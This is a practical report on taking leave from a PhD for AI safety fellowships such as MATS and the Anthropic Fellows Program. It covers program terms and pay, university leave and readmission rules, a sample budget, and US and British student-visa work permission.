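# Taking leave from a PhD for an AI safety fellowship or research program

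## What the programs ask of a doctoral student

Some doctoral students take three months to a year away from their degree for a full-time research program in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The program pays them and pairs each with a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides the project. Afterwards they return to their thesis or take a job. Two examples used throughout this report are MATS, run by a nonprofit of the same name in Berkeley and London, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that makes the Claude models.

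A leave of absence is an approved pause in enrollment, after which the student may resume the degree. British universities call it suspension, intermission or interruption. A student on an enrolled internship also works outside the university, but stays registered for the degree the whole time and so takes no leave. The placement itself is a fellowship, meaning a fixed-term, paid and mentored research post that carries no promise of a job. (Universities also use "fellowship" for money that supports a student's own studies. That is a different thing, and a student who writes to a graduate office about "a fellowship" should expect some confusion.)

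Doctoral students may need leave because both programs expect 40 hours a week, which leaves little room for a thesis, and most of their cohorts now overlap with teaching terms. MATS held its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year. That cohort ran from September 28 to December 4, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and the winter cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. Only the summer cohort falls during a break at universities on semesters.

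### MATS

The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work on their own research project, alone or with others who have the same mentor, and meet the mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on the MATS staff also follows the project. Fellows usually hand in a research plan around the middle and present their results at a symposium at the end. A doctoral student will find this way of working familiar, but the pace is faster because fellows have to choose a question, answer it and present the results within those 10 to 12 weeks.

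MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for a full 12 weeks. The stipend has risen from $15,000 for the same 12 weeks in summer 2026. MATS also provides housing, travel, office space, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. For winter 2027, it separately budgets up to $16,000 a month in computing for fellows on technical projects and up to $8,000 a month for the rest.

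A student who cannot commit 40 hours a week for the whole period may be able to negotiate. MATS may, case by case, reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for "exceptionally strong candidates" who have other large responsibilities. The stipend is reduced in proportion, so a half-time fellow would receive about $9,600 over 12 weeks. Half-time fellows must still regularly attend the core activities and most organized events, which is harder for students whose university is not near Berkeley or London. Remote participation is possible but depends mainly on the mentor's preference. Applicants with urgent prior commitments can also ask to arrive late or leave early.

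For a doctoral student, the flexible dates are probably more useful than the flexible hours. Two weeks of overlap with the end of term is a modest request, and MATS invites applicants to state their availability on the form. The 20-hour arrangement is an exception made for a few people, so it would be unwise to plan a term on the assumption of getting it.

The extension is a further funded period that usually starts about two weeks after the main program. MATS's *Summer 2022*, which gives the autumn 2026 terms despite its title, describes six months of funding by default, and fellows can apply later for six more. They can spend the extension in Berkeley, London or Washington, or work remotely if their mentor endorses it. Under these terms, they receive $7,680 a month for stipend and housing combined. Housing is free during the main program, so a fellow who rents a room in Berkeley may have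 less to spend during the extension.

In its notes for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that about 75% of fellows stay on for an extension. It accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one in recent cohorts, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly everyone applies. For most fellows, then, MATS is longer than a summer job, because they stay at least another half year after August. According to MATS, the extension makes up about 60% of the time that fellows spend in the program.

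### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's program is longer and pays more. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part. Fellows work on empirical questions that Anthropic's researchers pitch, mostly with openly available models and public tools, and aim for a public result such as a paper.

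Anthropic's postings for the 2026 cohorts offered a stipend of $3,850 a week. Its posting for the economics and policy track of the January 2027 cohort offers $4,615 a week, or about $80,000 over four months. The safety track probably pays the same, since both tracks belong to one program, but applicants can confirm this in the current job description. Fellows also receive about $15,000 a month for computing. The postings offer benefits and a shared workspace but no housing, so the gap between Anthropic's pay and MATS's is smaller than the difference in weekly stipends.

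Fellows on the safety track have had workspaces in Berkeley and London, and the January economics posting lists San Francisco. Anthropic also takes remote fellows who live in the United States, Britain or Canada and already have the right to work there full-time. Working remotely, a student can stay in the university's city, keep an apartment and see their advisor, but the fellowship still takes 40 hours a week.

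Anthropic's pilot was open to fellows with other obligations, such as coursework, but still expected 40 hours of research a week from each of them. Later postings for the safety track list full-time availability as a requirement. Anthropic is more flexible about dates. It asks people who cannot commit to all four months to apply anyway and state their constraints, and it reviews these requests case by case. It can also sometimes accommodate a start outside the usual cohort dates. A student with a fixed teaching duty in May might therefore reasonably ask to finish early, but the published terms include no part-time option for a student who hopes to write a thesis chapter in the afternoons.

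Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and set October 18, 2026 as the date for the January cohort. Its 2026 cohorts started in May, July and late September.

The MATS Residency, a separate and smaller program, has a more flexible timetable. It takes up to 30 residents a year in three intakes with rolling start dates, and MATS agrees on a schedule of research blocks with each resident. Offers for the winter intake go out in late December 2026. The rolling start dates could suit a student who has to finish a term or an experiment first.

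### Which places need a leave

Whether a student needs to take leave for a program depends on the university's calendar. The table is based on a common American calendar, in which the spring semester runs from mid-January to mid-May and the autumn semester begins in the last week of August. The MATS dates are for the summer 2027 cohort.

| Place | Time away | Semesters affected | Leave needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
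| MATS, summer only | June 1 to August 20, 2027 | None | No |
| MATS, summer plus 6-month extension | June 1, 2027 to early March 2028 | All of autumn, nearly half of spring | Yes, unless the university approves an enrolled internship |
| MATS, summer plus 12-month extension | June 1, 2027 to early September 2028 | Autumn, spring and the first days of the next autumn | Yes, unless the university approves an enrolled internship |
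| Anthropic, January cohort | January to May 2027 | All of spring | Yes, unless the university approves an enrolled internship |

A summer place is the easiest to arrange because it doesn't require leave, but the student may still need permission. Many doctoral students are paid to do research for their advisor over the summer, and the advisor will want to know that this work will stop. The academic calendar also matters. At a university on quarters, where the spring term may last until the middle of June, the student would miss either the first two weeks of MATS or the last two weeks of term. A doctorate that runs all year has no summer break in which to do the program.

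With an extension, the absence comes to roughly 9 or 15 months, counting the summer and the two weeks in between. The shorter absence ends in early March, well into the spring semester. A student who has finished coursework and is funded by a research grant might be able to return then, but one who has to teach or take classes may lose the whole spring, so that a six-month extension takes up a full academic year. The longer absence is less of a problem, as it runs only a week or so into the following autumn.

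Timing makes the extension even harder to arrange. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the work fellows complete during the 12 weeks, so the decision presumably comes only days or weeks before the autumn semester starts. That leaves very little time for a student who hasn't already looked into leave. Anyone who takes a summer place can prepare by asking in the spring how late the university accepts requests for autumn leave, and by telling the advisor that there is a good chance of one.

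The January place at Anthropic takes up the spring semester almost exactly. This suits someone who has just finished a degree, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an engineering school's careers office, recommends it especially to students who graduate in December. For a student in the middle of a doctorate, it means a semester away. A different start date doesn't completely solve this, because four months is about 17 weeks and the summer gap in the assumed calendar is about 15. A fellow who started in mid-May would still be working in mid-September, two or three weeks into the fall semester. That overlap is worth noting on the application form, and it is a much smaller request to make of Anthropic or a department than a missing semester.

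### Odds, and the order in which to do things

MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. That rate covers everyone who applies, from undergraduates to senior engineers. A doctoral student with publications may well have a better chance than average, since MATS lists a record of research among the marks of its strongest candidates. Even if that chance were three times the average, the student would still probably be rejected. Anthropic's announcement gives no admission rate.

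Applying takes a moderate amount of time. MATS tells applicants to set aside a few hours for the first stage, which includes two longer written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the empirical track then take a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors may add interviews and tasks. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) logs one person's applications to seven programs. The MATS application took 22 hours and did not lead to an offer, while the application to Astra, a full-time program in Berkeley, took 17.5 hours and did. All seven together took about 63 hours and had produced three offers when the log appeared, including one from SPAR, which yeedrag lists as online and unpaid. This is only one person's experience, but it gives a fair idea of the time involved, which is a week or two of work. Some of that work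 can be reused, since Astra accepted the coding score and references from the MATS application.

It makes sense to apply first and arrange the leave after being accepted. MATS's published acceptance rate is below 10%, so a student who negotiated leave before applying would usually have done so for nothing. MATS does not hold earlier applications against applicants, and routinely admits people who have applied many times.

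A student who waits for an offer has little time to arrange leave. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers were due in early to mid-November for a start on January 19. Applicants for summer 2026 were to hear between mid-March and early April, for a start in June. Both schedules leave roughly two to two and a half months to settle everything with the university. Anthropic may leave less, since its October 18 deadline came at most three months before a January start, and the assessments and interviews had to fit in between. Before applying, a student can read the university's rules on leave and note the deadlines without having to request anything.

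MATS asks for the names of two referees on its first application form and contacts them only if the application advances. A doctoral student's obvious referee is their advisor, who may therefore hear of the plan before the university does. It is better for the advisor to learn about the application from the student than from a MATS questionnaire. The form for the summer 2027 cohort opens on December 17, 2026.

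## Getting the time from the university and the advisor

A student whose fellowship or research program runs into term time needs the university's permission to be away and, in practice, the advisor's agreement first. Some universities grant a leave of absence, while others make the student withdraw and apply for readmission, even when everyone expects the student back after one semester. Some departments let the student stay enrolled while working elsewhere.

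### Asking for a leave

Universities differ on whether paid work elsewhere is a good enough reason to take leave. Carnegie Mellon's *Taking a Leave from CMU* lists "a professional opportunity" as a reason, alongside illness and family commitments. Stanford's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students* lists no accepted reasons and gives the decision to the student's department.

The University of Oxford's *Guidance on changes of circumstance for postgraduate research students* (2024, last revised April 2026) allows an internship or a full-time paid job under certain conditions. The student should normally agree on it with the department at least a term ahead and has to show proof of the offer. The work should last at least a term and be necessary for or relevant to the degree. A machine learning student should have little trouble showing that an AI safety fellowship is relevant, but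 a pure mathematician may have to argue for it.

The engineering department at the University of Cambridge has listed what looks like the opposite condition: an internship or research fellowship qualifies if it is "not intrinsic to your research" and helps the student's career. The difference is probably because Cambridge has a separate permission called leave to work away. Cambridge's *Non-medical intermission (postgraduate taught)* rules out breaks for internships and fellowships, but only for taught courses. According to the Cambridge students' union's *Intermission Report*, most postgraduates can apply for a break to take up a research fellowship or internship.

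The number of people who must approve also varies. At Stanford, the department reviews the request and the registrar approves it. Carnegie Mellon requires signatures from the home department and the dean's office. At Cambridge, the Student Registry decides after considering the views of the college tutor, supervisor, department and degree committee, so one slow reply can hold up the application. The MIT-WHOI Joint Program, a doctorate MIT runs with an oceanographic institute, asks students to talk to their advisor and then send a short memo describing the internship, the training they hope to get and the term they will miss. A similar memo would be a good start at any university.

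Stanford expects the leave form 30 days before the quarter starts, and the computer science department at the University of Cambridge advises applying at least a month ahead. A student who gets a MATS offer in mid-November can meet both for a January start. Oxford's notice period of one term is harder to meet, because a student leaving in January would need an agreement by about October, before MATS makes its offers. The student could ask the department in early autumn for approval conditional on an offer.

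### Getting back in

Returning is usually easier after a leave of absence than after a withdrawal, but the student may still need approval. Under Carnegie Mellon's *Student Return* (1996), graduate students negotiate their return with their department. The department can refuse, and the student can appeal to the dean. Carnegie Mellon now asks students to start this process by November 15 for a spring return and July 15 for an autumn one. A fellow in an autumn MATS cohort who wants to return in spring would have to apply mid-program, possibly before knowing whether they will get an extension. At Oxford, the department or college can set conditions for the return when it approves the suspension.

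MIT has no ordinary leave of absence for a fellowship or research program, but its *Leaves, accommodations, and time away* describes a temporary withdrawal for "significant professional or educational opportunities". Students typically withdraw for a semester or a year, with a written plan to return, and can't withdraw for only part of a semester. Under MIT's *Withdrawal, readmission*, the department's graduate committee must approve the return, considering the student's record, the length of the absence and the resources the department expects to have. The department must also supply a letter with a funding plan.

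Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department also requires continuous registration, so a break means withdrawing. Readmission "is not guaranteed", according to the department's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). To return, a student must apply at least six weeks before the semester, with a letter from a professor promising academic, research and financial support. Students who return to the same program within five years can re-enroll without competing for admission again, according to another UC Berkeley page, but they still need that letter.

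At MIT and Berkeley, a student can't return until someone has agreed to fund them. That commitment is much easier to ask for before leaving, while the student is still working in the group.

### What stops during the absence

The table compares the rules that matter most for a fellowship. The MIT and Berkeley rows cover withdrawal because that is the route a student would take. The Cambridge row gives the rules for computer science students.

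| University | Longest absence | Paid work as a reason | Degree clock | Stipend | Health insurance | Housing and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | One year, plus one more on request | Department decides | Candidacy deadline doesn't move | Expect none | Ask before filing | Full tuition refund if the request arrives by the first day of classes |
| MIT | Usually a semester or a year | Yes | Agree on a new timeline with the department | None | Normal student benefits stop | Student housing ends; $90 to return after three or more semesters |
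| UC Berkeley EECS | Five years for simple re-enrollment | No set list | Courses over seven years old may need a petition | Expect none | Student can buy a plan for non-registered students | No term fees if the student withdraws before instruction starts |
| Carnegie Mellon | Ask the department | Yes | Separate policy once only the dissertation remains | No student employment | Ask before filing | No university housing |
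| University of Oxford | Three terms at a time, six in total | Yes, with conditions | Stops | Ask the funder | Public health service in Britain; buy cover for the US | Fees pause but may be higher on return; check housing |
| University of Cambridge | Ask the Student Registry | Yes, for most postgraduates | Stops | Stops | Public health service in Britain; buy cover for the US | Ask the college |

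Whether leave counts toward the degree deadline matters most to students who are already behind. After a four-month fellowship, a Stanford student who had two years left to finish would have 20 months, while an Oxford student would still have the full two years.

Taking leave has some smaller consequences that are easy to miss. The University of Oxford's *Changes in student status* says that students lose their exemption from council tax, a local tax on housing, while they are suspended. At Berkeley, the autumn insurance plan ends on December 31, so a fellow who withdraws for the spring needs new cover from January 1, possibly weeks before the program starts. Students also need to avoid scheduling exams during the absence, because Oxford cancels the result of any progress examination completed in a suspended term, and Stanford doesn't let students fulfill degree requirements while on leave.

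A student with an outside award, such as a US National Science Foundation fellowship or a studentship from UK Research and Innovation, also needs to check the funder's rules. Oxford warns that funders may require a separate application and that their rules on suspension may differ from its own. Before accepting a place, the student should ask whether the award pauses or keeps running, how long it can pause, and whether the funder allows paid work in the meantime. Students should apply before they leave, because a funder that has already paid a stipend for months later counted as suspended may not fund all the remaining terms.

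### Staying enrolled instead

Students who stay enrolled during an internship don't need to be readmitted afterward. Dartmouth's *CSMP PhD Student Internship* is a registered course for one group of doctoral students. A full-time internship counts as three units of coursework, for up to two quarters, and Dartmouth says it should not lengthen the degree. Students must normally pass their qualifying exam first. Harvard Medical School also has its doctoral interns enroll in a course for each term they are away.

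Other departments forbid this. Since July 15, 2026, MIT's *EECS Policy for Internships* (2026) has allowed internships only in the summer and in MIT's short January session. The ban on autumn and spring internships includes part-time and remote work. Students can ask by August 5 to extend a summer internship by two weeks, but they lose their first half-month of autumn pay and owe $5,544.44 in tuition. For a student who earns $4,000 a month, the extension would cost about $7,500. Two more weeks at Anthropic's 2026 rate would pay $7,700, so the student would gain almost no money.

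Elsewhere at MIT, a student who has passed the general exams and spent four terms in residence may have a better option. MIT's *Nonresident doctoral thesis research status* describes a reduced form of registration that costs about 5% of normal tuition for the first three terms. MIT accepts outside employment unrelated to the thesis as a possible reason. The student can't hold a research or teaching post or live in student housing, and must still arrange supervision for the thesis. The deadlines are November 15 for spring and July 15 for autumn, so a MATS fellow who gets an extension in August would be too late for the autumn. An EECS student would also need to ask whether the department's ban on internships rules this out.

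Research in absentia is another form of registration, for students who do their degree research away from campus. The University of California's *Fee Policy for Graduate Student In Absentia Registration* (2021) charges 15% of both tuition and the student services fee, plus the full health insurance fee and any nonresident tuition. Once they advance to candidacy, doctoral students can use it for up to two years, and they can keep a research assistantship. The research must relate directly to the degree and require the student to work outside the area around the campus. A Berkeley student could therefore make a better case for a place in London than for one at the MATS or Anthropic workspaces in Berkeley.

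MIT's *Thesis research in absentia* sets stricter terms. The student owes full tuition and works full-time on the thesis under MIT supervision, though a research assistantship can usually continue. This arrangement makes sense only if the fellowship project will become part of the thesis. An advisor may be reluctant to spend grant money on a semester of work for another organization.

MIT also offers an unpaid "professional development" leave, but it releases the student only from a research or teaching job. The student remains enrolled, still has to make academic progress and loses tuition support. For a full-time internship, MIT says the student may need to combine this leave with nonresident status or a temporary withdrawal.

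### A budget for four months

This example is for a US student who spends the spring semester at Anthropic, at the $3,850 a week listed in Anthropic's 2026 postings. PhD pay, insurance and rent are round assumptions that readers can replace with their own figures. The example counts four and a half months of PhD pay and insurance because a student who leaves for a semester usually gives up the whole semester's pay.

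| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Program stipend | 17 weeks at $3,850 | +$65,450 |
| Lost PhD pay | 4.5 months at $4,000 | −$18,000 |
| Health insurance | 4.5 months at $600 | −$2,700 |
| Room near the program, while keeping the apartment at home | 4 months at $2,500 | −$10,000 |
| Gain before tax | | $34,750 |

Even if the student paid 30% of the program stipend in tax, they would end up about $15,000 ahead. Subletting the apartment or working remotely would increase that gain. The student may also avoid the insurance cost, since Anthropic offers benefits. At the higher rate in the January 2027 economics posting, the stipend would be $13,000 larger.

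MATS pays $19,200 for twelve weeks, while missing a semester costs the same student $20,700 in pay and insurance. Housing is free, so the student roughly breaks even, and may lose a little after tax. In the summer the student gives up only about three months of pay, or $12,000, and comes out $7,200 ahead before tax. A student who can choose between cohorts therefore also has a financial reason to prefer the summer one.

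### What the advisor gives up

An advisor who agrees to a leave loses a researcher for at least a semester. If a grant pays the student, the advisor may have promised the funder results that depend on that student's work. Someone else may have to take over the student's teaching. The student may also not come back, or may come back much later than planned. Most MATS fellows stay for an extension. An advisor who agreed to 12 weeks and learns in August that the student will be away for another six months has good reason to be annoyed.

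On the assumptions above, a semester away saves the advisor $18,000 in pay, plus any tuition and insurance that the grant covers. This helps an advisor who is short of funds. UC Berkeley EECS notes that advisors may suggest a summer internship for financial reasons, but warns that this could slow the student's research. If the grant ends in June, though, the advisor may not be able to spend the savings later.

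The student may also bring back new methods, contacts and a paper. These are more useful to the advisor if the fellowship is close to the group's own work. An advisor in machine learning could gain a new line of research, while one in computational chemistry would mostly be doing the student a favor.

The student should come to the meeting with a plan, which could give dates that avoid the main grant deadlines and name someone willing to cover the teaching. If the advisor still says no, the student can suggest a place in a summer program or a later cohort. If the advisor's real objection is to AI safety as a subject, the student may have to consider changing topic or advisor, which is a much bigger decision than taking a semester off. UC Berkeley EECS lets students change advisors but tells them to ask whether the new one has funding.

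### Does a break make students less likely to finish?

Advisors may worry that students who leave won't finish the degree. The overall completion rate for students who take a break can't show how likely this is for fellows, because people interrupt a doctorate for very different reasons. Suppose 100 students take a break, 80 because of illness or money problems and 20 for a fellowship. If 40 of the first group and 16 of the second finish, the completion rate is 56% for everyone who took a break but 80% for the fellows.

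Even the 80% wouldn't show how the fellowship affected completion. That requires a comparison with similar students who turned down an offer, because programs select people who may be more likely than average to finish anyway. Some fellows also leave the doctorate for a job they prefer, and a completion rate counts them the same way as those who give up. A student deciding on a leave will learn more from asking the department how many people have taken one for an internship, and what happened to them.

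### What to settle in writing

MIT requires a written plan before a temporary withdrawal. Elsewhere, an exchange of emails with the advisor and the graduate office may be enough. It should cover these points:

- The date of return, and whether the student may accept an extension.
- Who will pay the student in the first semester back, and from which grant or teaching post.
- Which papers the student will finish before leaving, who will take over the others, and whether that changes the order of authors.
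- Who will be an author on papers from the fellowship, and whether the student will list the university as an affiliation. An advisor who takes no part in the work would not normally be an author.
- Who owns the code and results, and what the student may discuss with the research group. The program's contract will probably decide much of this, so the student should read it before signing.
- Whether the work may go into the thesis.

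Ownership of the work needs particular care when the fellowship is close to the student's existing research. MIT's *Conflict of interest* tells students to disclose outside professional work in writing to their research supervisor and the department's graduate officer, among others. Students should also ask before reusing code from their advisor's group.

Students who count on the fellowship to produce a thesis chapter are taking a risk. Harvard Medical School generally doesn't allow internship work to count toward the thesis. It makes exceptions only if the student writes to the program director and the dissertation committee, the work fits the theme of the thesis, and the advisor and employer both agree. Anthropic's fellows aim to publish their work, which should make permission easier to get. Even so, it is best to ask before the project starts, while the student can still choose a different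 one.

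## Visas and permission to work

For an international student, a leave of absence can end the immigration status that allows them to stay and work in the country. If a department grants two students the same semester off, an American can spend it at Anthropic, but an Indian classmate would normally have to leave the United States within about two weeks and could not legally work there in the meantime.

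Most international students at US universities hold F-1 status, which is for full-time study. J-1 status is for exchange visitors, including visiting researchers, interns, and some degree students (mainly those funded by a sponsor).

### What a leave does to F-1 status

F-1 students must enroll full-time in every required term, typically autumn and spring, according to MIT's *U.S. Student Immigration Status Information*. A student on leave isn't enrolled, so the university can't keep their immigration record active in SEVIS, a federal database. If the designated school official who maintains the record, usually someone in the international office, approves the withdrawal beforehand, the student has 15 days to leave the country. A student who stops attending without approval has no grace period. The 60-day grace period applies only after a student finishes the degree or authorized training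 that follows it.

F-1 work permission depends on an active record, so a student can't take a leave to work in a Berkeley office. The same applies to unpaid or remote work. MIT warns that the government defines work by the activity itself, regardless of pay or where the employer is.

A leave can still suit a student who has the right to work in another country. A Canadian citizen at Stanford could join Anthropic's program remotely from Toronto, and a British citizen could use the London workspace.

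If a student wants to return within five months, the university can usually ask the government to reactivate their old SEVIS record. After a longer absence, the student needs a new I-20 (the university's certificate of eligibility for F-1 status), must pay the SEVIS fee again and may need a new visa. They must also complete another full academic year before they qualify for off-campus work. A student close to finishing could graduate before then, and so lose the right to work in the US after the degree.

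A leave of one semester can exceed the limit if summer follows it. On the semester calendar used earlier, a student who misses the autumn is away from late August to mid-January, or just under five months. A student who misses the spring is also away for the summer, for a total of more than seven months.

### CPT and OPT

A student who stays enrolled keeps F-1 status and can apply for permission to work off campus through either Curricular Practical Training (CPT) or Optional Practical Training (OPT). Both normally require a full academic year of full-time study first.

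Curricular practical training (CPT) is for work that forms part of the degree. The Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), the federal office that certifies universities to host international students, defines this work in its *Guidance for Designated School Officials regarding Curricular Practical Training* (2026). The work must be "an integral part of an established curriculum", and the employer must have a cooperative agreement with the university. After the student gets an offer, the department links it to a course or requirement, and the student asks the school official for authorization. The official checks that the work relates directly to the student's major and updates the student's record. No agency outside the university has to approve it, so CPT can be fast enough for an offer that arrives two months before the start date.

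CPT has no fixed maximum, but a student who accumulates 12 months of full-time CPT (more than 20 hours a week) can no longer get OPT at the same degree level, as *SEVP Tightens F-1 Visa CPT Eligibility Rules in 2026* explains. Four months at Anthropic is well within the limit, but a student who has already spent three summers of three months each on full-time CPT would reach 13 months. A MATS summer with a six-month extension comes to almost nine months. A 12-month extension brings the total to almost 15, so the student loses OPT.

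OPT doesn't have to be part of the curriculum. The work must relate directly to the student's major, and the student needs a recommendation from the school official and approval from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) gives the limits as 12 months at each level of education, plus 24 months for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Students can use some of the 12 months before they graduate. During term they can normally work only 20 hours a week, but a doctoral student who has only the thesis left can work full-time.

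Any OPT used before graduation comes off the 12 months, and MIT notes that most students prefer to save it. A student who spends four months of OPT on a fellowship has eight left after the degree, but would still have all twelve if they used CPT instead. *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs as additional H-1B changes loom* (Mitropoulos and Richard, 2026) reports a proposed extra fee of $103,265 on many petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. An employer facing that fee may want to see a graduate work on OPT first, so unused OPT may soon become more valuable.

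J-1 degree students instead use Academic Training, which their J-1 sponsor authorizes. MIT's *Academic Training (AT) Information* limits it to 20 hours a week in autumn and spring and requires at least 60% of the work to be in person. A J-1 student at MIT could therefore spend the summer at MATS in Berkeley, but couldn't accept a full-time place at Anthropic in January or a fully remote place at any time of year.

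| | CPT | OPT before graduation | Academic Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | F-1 | F-1 | J-1 |
| Who authorizes it | School official | USCIS, after the school official recommends it | J-1 sponsor, often the university |
| Link to the degree | Part of the curriculum and related to the major | Related to the major | Related to the major |
| Full-time work in term | Yes, if the university agrees | Only after all coursework | No, at MIT |
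| Limit | 12 months full-time ends OPT eligibility | 12 months, shared with OPT after graduation | 36 months for a PhD, or the length of the program if shorter |
| Usual wait | Depends on the university | 90 to 120 days | 10 business days at MIT |

Curricular Practical Training (CPT) is the best option for most F-1 students, and it is why an enrolled internship may work when a leave does not. A registered internship course like Dartmouth's gives the school official a course to cite when authorizing CPT. The department must still allow the absence. MIT EECS bans term-time internships, so its students can't use CPT for a program that starts in January, even if immigration law would allow it.

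### Whether universities are granting CPT

For three months in 2026, CPT was nearly unusable for fellowships. Universities had long granted it for training that carried academic credit or was required for the degree. In August, SEVP told universities in two messages that the training had to be compulsory for every student in the program. No doctorate is likely to require every student to do an AI safety fellowship. Brown and USC restricted CPT to degree requirements, and Harvard stopped offering it at five of its schools, including the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. At Columbia, the restrictions kept more than 120 students from getting authorization that autumn, according to *Columbia to resume review of international student work authorization applications* (Chien and Cosgrove, 2026).

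On November 17 a federal judge in Boston, Julia Kobick, barred the government from enforcing the messages while a lawsuit by four higher education groups continues. She found that the groups were likely to win because the government had changed its interpretation without explaining why. The Harvard Crimson's *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Restriction on Student Work Authorizations* (2026) reports that Berkeley had resumed processing requests by November 19, while Harvard had not changed its guidance. Columbia said it would review applications again. The Daily Bruin's *Judge temporarily blocks limits on international students’ work authorizations* (2026) points out that the injunction doesn't require any university to grant CPT. UCLA was still considering what to do on November 18.

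A student at a university that has resumed CPT still takes some risk. The injunction is temporary, and the lawyers Mitropoulos and Richard warned in August that a CPT authorization the government later questions could complicate a future visa or green card application. They also thought the messages left it unclear how SEVP would treat training that is essential to a dissertation but isn't listed as a degree requirement. A doctoral student's strongest argument for CPT is probably that the training is essential to the dissertation, so a letter from the advisor explaining how the project contributes to the thesis would be worth having on file, even if the international office doesn't ask for one.

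### The proposed OPT fee and the four-year limit

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $70,000 for a student's initial Optional Practical Training (OPT) and $30,000 for any subsequent OPT. The university would pay when it recommends the student. The fee would also apply to OPT before graduation, because the proposal covers "any type of OPT", as quoted in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026). *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, adds that a student who did an internship before graduating and worked afterwards could trigger the fee more than once.

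A university is very unlikely to pay $70,000 so that a student can spend four months elsewhere, when the fellowship itself pays about $65,000. If the rule takes effect, OPT before graduation will effectively disappear as a route into these programs. The rule is still a proposal, however. The comment period closed on November 9, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), and DHS must review the comments before issuing a final rule. Universities or employers may then sue, as opponents of a $100,000 H-1B fee did successfully. The fee would not apply to students whose OPT is approved before it takes effect, so anyone who needs OPT has a reason to apply early.

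Students can disregard another rule that many university websites still describe as coming into force, because a judge has vacated it. The rule, which DHS published in July 2026, would have admitted F-1 and J-1 students for at most four years at a time, after which they would have had to ask the federal government for an extension. Most doctorates at Harvard take five years or more (Gibson, 2026, *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*), so a semester spent on a fellowship would have made a tight schedule worse.

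The DHS duration of status rule never took effect. A judge postponed it on September 14 and vacated it entirely on November 16, so students can still stay for as long as they remain in their program. According to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026), the government appealed the September order, but an appeals court put that appeal on hold. No appeal of the November judgment was known as of November 18. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which gives it until mid-January 2027.

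### What the programs offer

Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. They must have, or independently obtain, full-time work authorization in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must be in that country during the program. An F-1 student should ask early whether CPT or OPT counts and, for CPT, who would sign the agreement with the university. Constellation runs the Berkeley workspace and also handles recruitment, so it may be unclear whether the paperwork should name Constellation or Anthropic as the employer. Anthropic does sponsor visas for many permanent staff, so this restriction needn't discourage a fellow who hopes for a job there.

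MATS provides J-1 visas for fellows who come to Berkeley from abroad, and requires fellows on a J-1 to participate full-time. It offers London as a likely alternative for people who have trouble getting a US visa, but gives no visa support there, so this option helps only those who can already work in Britain.

MATS's FAQ doesn't name the category of J-1 it uses. Fellows should ask, because the category determines how long they can stay and when they can return:

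- A J-1 intern must be studying at a university outside the US or have graduated within the past year, and can stay for up to 12 months. That covers the main program and a six-month extension, but not a 12-month one.
- A short-term scholar can stay for six months, which is too short for any extension in the US.
- A research scholar can stay for up to five years. Once the program ends, however, they can't come back as a J-1 research scholar or professor for 24 months, even if they stayed for only 12 weeks.

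The 24-month bar is a serious drawback for a doctoral student, since many foreign postdocs in the US hold that kind of J-1. A fellow who finished MATS in August 2027 could not start a postdoc on that visa until August 2029, though the university might be able to sponsor a different one.

Some J-1 visitors must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. According to MIT, the usual reasons are funding from the US or home government, or a field of study listed for the visitor's country. The visa or the accompanying form shows whether the requirement applies. A student whose home government would keep paying a scholarship during the fellowship should first ask whether that would trigger the requirement.

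### Student visas in Britain

A doctoral student on a British Student visa can normally work up to 20 hours a week in term and full-time in vacations. Universities usually treat a doctorate as year-round study, so a doctoral student's vacation is the few weeks of annual leave they agree with their supervisor, which won't cover a 12-week program. The visa also forbids self-employment, so a contract that treats the fellow as an independent contractor could break the visa's conditions even at a few hours a week.

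An exception covers work placements that are an integral and assessed part of the course. Some doctoral training programs include placements, but few doctorates have one that an outside fellowship could satisfy.

Suspending the degree doesn't give someone on a Student visa the right to work full-time, because a suspension doesn't count as a vacation. If it lasts more than 60 days, the university normally has to stop sponsoring the student and tell the Home Office, which then usually cuts the visa short. The student then has to leave Britain and apply for a new visa before resuming the degree. Oxford's rule allowing a suspension for a full-time job is therefore useful mainly to students who don't need a Student visa. The Home Office revises its rules often, and a university's visa team can confirm the current ones.

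### Three cases

An F-1 student with a place at Anthropic starting in January should speak to the international office before requesting leave. If the university has resumed CPT and the department has a suitable internship course, the student can register for it, get the employer's paperwork signed and start on time.

OPT would probably come too late. Tulane University's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) Application Season Fall 2026* gives the average USCIS wait as 90 to 120 days, so a student who applied in early December might have an answer between early March and early April. USCIS has offered faster processing for an extra fee, so it is worth checking whether that is available. Otherwise, the best option is to ask Anthropic for a later start. The department would also have less reason to object to a summer start, but the student would still need CPT or OPT, even if they had no classes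 then.

**A student at a European university with a place at MATS in Berkeley** has the simplest of the three cases, because MATS provides the visa and a citizen studying in their own country can take leave without affecting their right to live there. The student should find out the J-1 category before accepting, particularly if they hope for a US postdoc. Time may be short, because the student has to get the sponsor's documents and attend an appointment at a US consulate between the offer and the start date.

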